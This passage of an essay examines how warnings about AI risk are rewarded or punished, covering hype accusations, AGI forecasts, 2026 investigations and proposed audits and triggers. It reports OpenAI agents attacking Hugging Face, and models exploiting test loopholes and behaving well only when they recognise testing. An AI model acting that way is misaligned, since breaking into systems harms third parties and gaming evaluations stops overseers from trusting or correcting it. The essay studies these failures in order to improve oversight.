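Critics also accuse people who warn about AI of advertising it, because a technology powerful enough to end civilisation sounds like a good investment. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that those who warn most loudly of existential risks have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. In CMSWire's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng accuses some large companies of spreading fear of extinction because they do not want to compete with freely available models. Garry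 Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, thinks alarm may help large companies unintentionally, by leading to rules that only they can afford to follow. Both men back smaller AI companies, so they too have an interest in the argument.

The charge of greed is most plausible when a company issues a frightening statement and then sells the product anyway. It doesn't explain why OpenAI would shelve a release, or why academics with nothing to sell agree with the warnings. Nor does it show that a warning is false, since a company can profit from saying something true. But it does make warning riskier. Someone who warns about AI may be accused of greed before anyone knows whether the warning is right, whereas someone who warns about a volcano looks foolish if the alarm proves false.

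### Fear of crying wolf among AI researchers

Some people who take the danger seriously think their colleagues are using up the field's credibility too fast. In a December 2025 interview for MIT Technology Review, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said she was worried about predictions that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can, would arrive by about 2027. If it did not, she expected people to say that nobody should listen to the forecasters again. She thought this would be unfair to anyone who had called it only a possibility and would also hurt people who had never predicted a date.

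This last problem gives individual researchers a reason to make bolder predictions than their colleagues would like. Suppose a researcher gains 10 units of attention by predicting AGI within two years. If the prediction fails, the researcher loses 5 units of reputation, and 100 colleagues lose 1 unit each. Even if the prediction is certain to fail, the researcher gains 5 units overall, while the colleagues lose 100 in total.

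Toner does not think the danger is remote. In an essay listed on the Effective Altruism Forum as *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, she recalls that predicting human-level AI before 2050 used to be a bold claim. In 2016, one writer took 8,500 words to argue that advanced AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Predicting that it will arrive in the 2030s now sounds cautious only because other forecasters expect it sooner.

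The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims that AGI is imminent, shares the concern about credibility. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he writes that people may ignore the warnings when true AGI does arrive. He also argues that exaggerated claims made governments covet the technology and start using unreliable systems in war. If he is right, a false alarm about AI can cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Including that harm in F raises the public's threshold for warning.

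Critics dismissed forecasts of imminent AGI before their dates had passed. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces the interviews that included Toner's, quotes David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". One weak product could not prove that, because even the boldest forecasts had more than a year left to run. Stuart Russell replied that the case for concern had never depended on AGI being imminent. Most of the 20 people interviewed had moved their forecasts slightly later.

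### Whether the events of 2026 made silence costlier

The attack on Hugging Face was easy to notice and trace to OpenAI. It had a specific date and an identifiable victim, and in August OpenAI, METR and another research group published reports on what the agents had done. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios. In October, current and recently departed employees of AI companies testified to the New York City Council, KSAT reported.

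The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

The penalties remain uncertain. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report serious safety incidents and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's revenue had passed $40 billion a year, or about $1 million every 13 minutes. Lost customers, lawsuits and a delayed product would hurt the company far more than a fine.

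All these investigations were aimed at companies, although outside assessors had also made statements that critics could have used. In a February report, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. Five months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were attacking another company. The statement is still defensible, because the report defined loss of control as a situation with no clear way to regain control, and OpenAI did stop its agents. Bengio and colleagues had also warned that models were getting better at finding loopholes in tests. If they had worded their reassurance less carefully, it could have become the best-known sentence in the report.

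The events of 2026 therefore made missed warnings more damaging to developers, and perhaps to the staff who advise them. There is little sign that missed warnings became more damaging to the international panels or to researchers who kept quiet. The events probably also made false alarms less damaging for everyone, because it is harder to mock a warning about uncontrolled AI after several real break-ins.

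### Remedies for AI assessment

Publishing probabilities would make the international reports more useful and easier to check. Each author could anonymously submit a probability for each of the four OECD scenarios, and the report could show the spread of answers. If a precaution was worthwhile whenever rapid acceleration was more than 10% likely, officials could see whether most authors put the chance above 10%. Anonymity would protect authors who fear looking alarmist, and outsiders could still score the group's forecasts in 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that such numbers have no sound basis. Letting authors answer "don't know" and publishing how many did would partly meet this objection.

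Triggers fixed in advance would help companies make expensive decisions. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing risks as their models improve. These plans often say that the company will add certain safeguards if a model passes a certain level of danger. Such a trigger makes a warning less personal, because the employee who reports a test result does not have to argue for a delay.

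The main weakness of these triggers, as Anthropic's change of policy shows, is that the company that wrote the rule can rewrite it. A model that behaves well only in tests would also stay below any threshold based on its test scores, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A better trigger would include incidents in real use, and the company would need a regulator or an outside auditor to agree before changing it.

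Audits usually examine what assessors said, but an audit of missed warnings would have to start from the incidents that occurred. Suppose a panel issued 30 warnings over several years, 12 of them unfounded, and warned of 14 of the 20 serious incidents in that period. A critic who looked only at the warnings would find that 40% were unfounded and ask the panel to warn less readily, while one who looked only at the incidents would find that the panel had missed 30% and ask it to warn more readily. The panel needs both figures, along with an estimate of the harm each error did.

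Auditors would also need records of the warnings that company staff raised and managers rejected. They would have to judge those warnings by what people knew at the time, or outcome bias would make every ignored warning before a disaster look obviously right. Outsiders rarely have such records. The UN panel found that existing safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies choose to disclose, according to Business Standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, calls on governments to get more transparency and regular reporting from the leading developers.

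Both international reports have already adopted one remedy, separating assessment from decision. This lets scientists from rival countries work together and spares them blame for policies they did not choose. But everyone may then assume that somebody else will raise the alarm. At the launch of the UN panel's report, Ressa repeated Guterres's line that the world "can no longer say we did not know". That puts the responsibility on governments, but only for dangers the panel described clearly enough to act on. The panel plans to issue short papers as developments arise, and its members could agree in advance what kind of evidence would oblige them to publish one within days.

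Developers need the separation more than the panels do, because the company that tests a model also profits from releasing it. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work within the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see internal warning signs like those that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. Their independence would depend on who paid them, whether the company could dismiss them, and whether they needed its permission to publish a warning.
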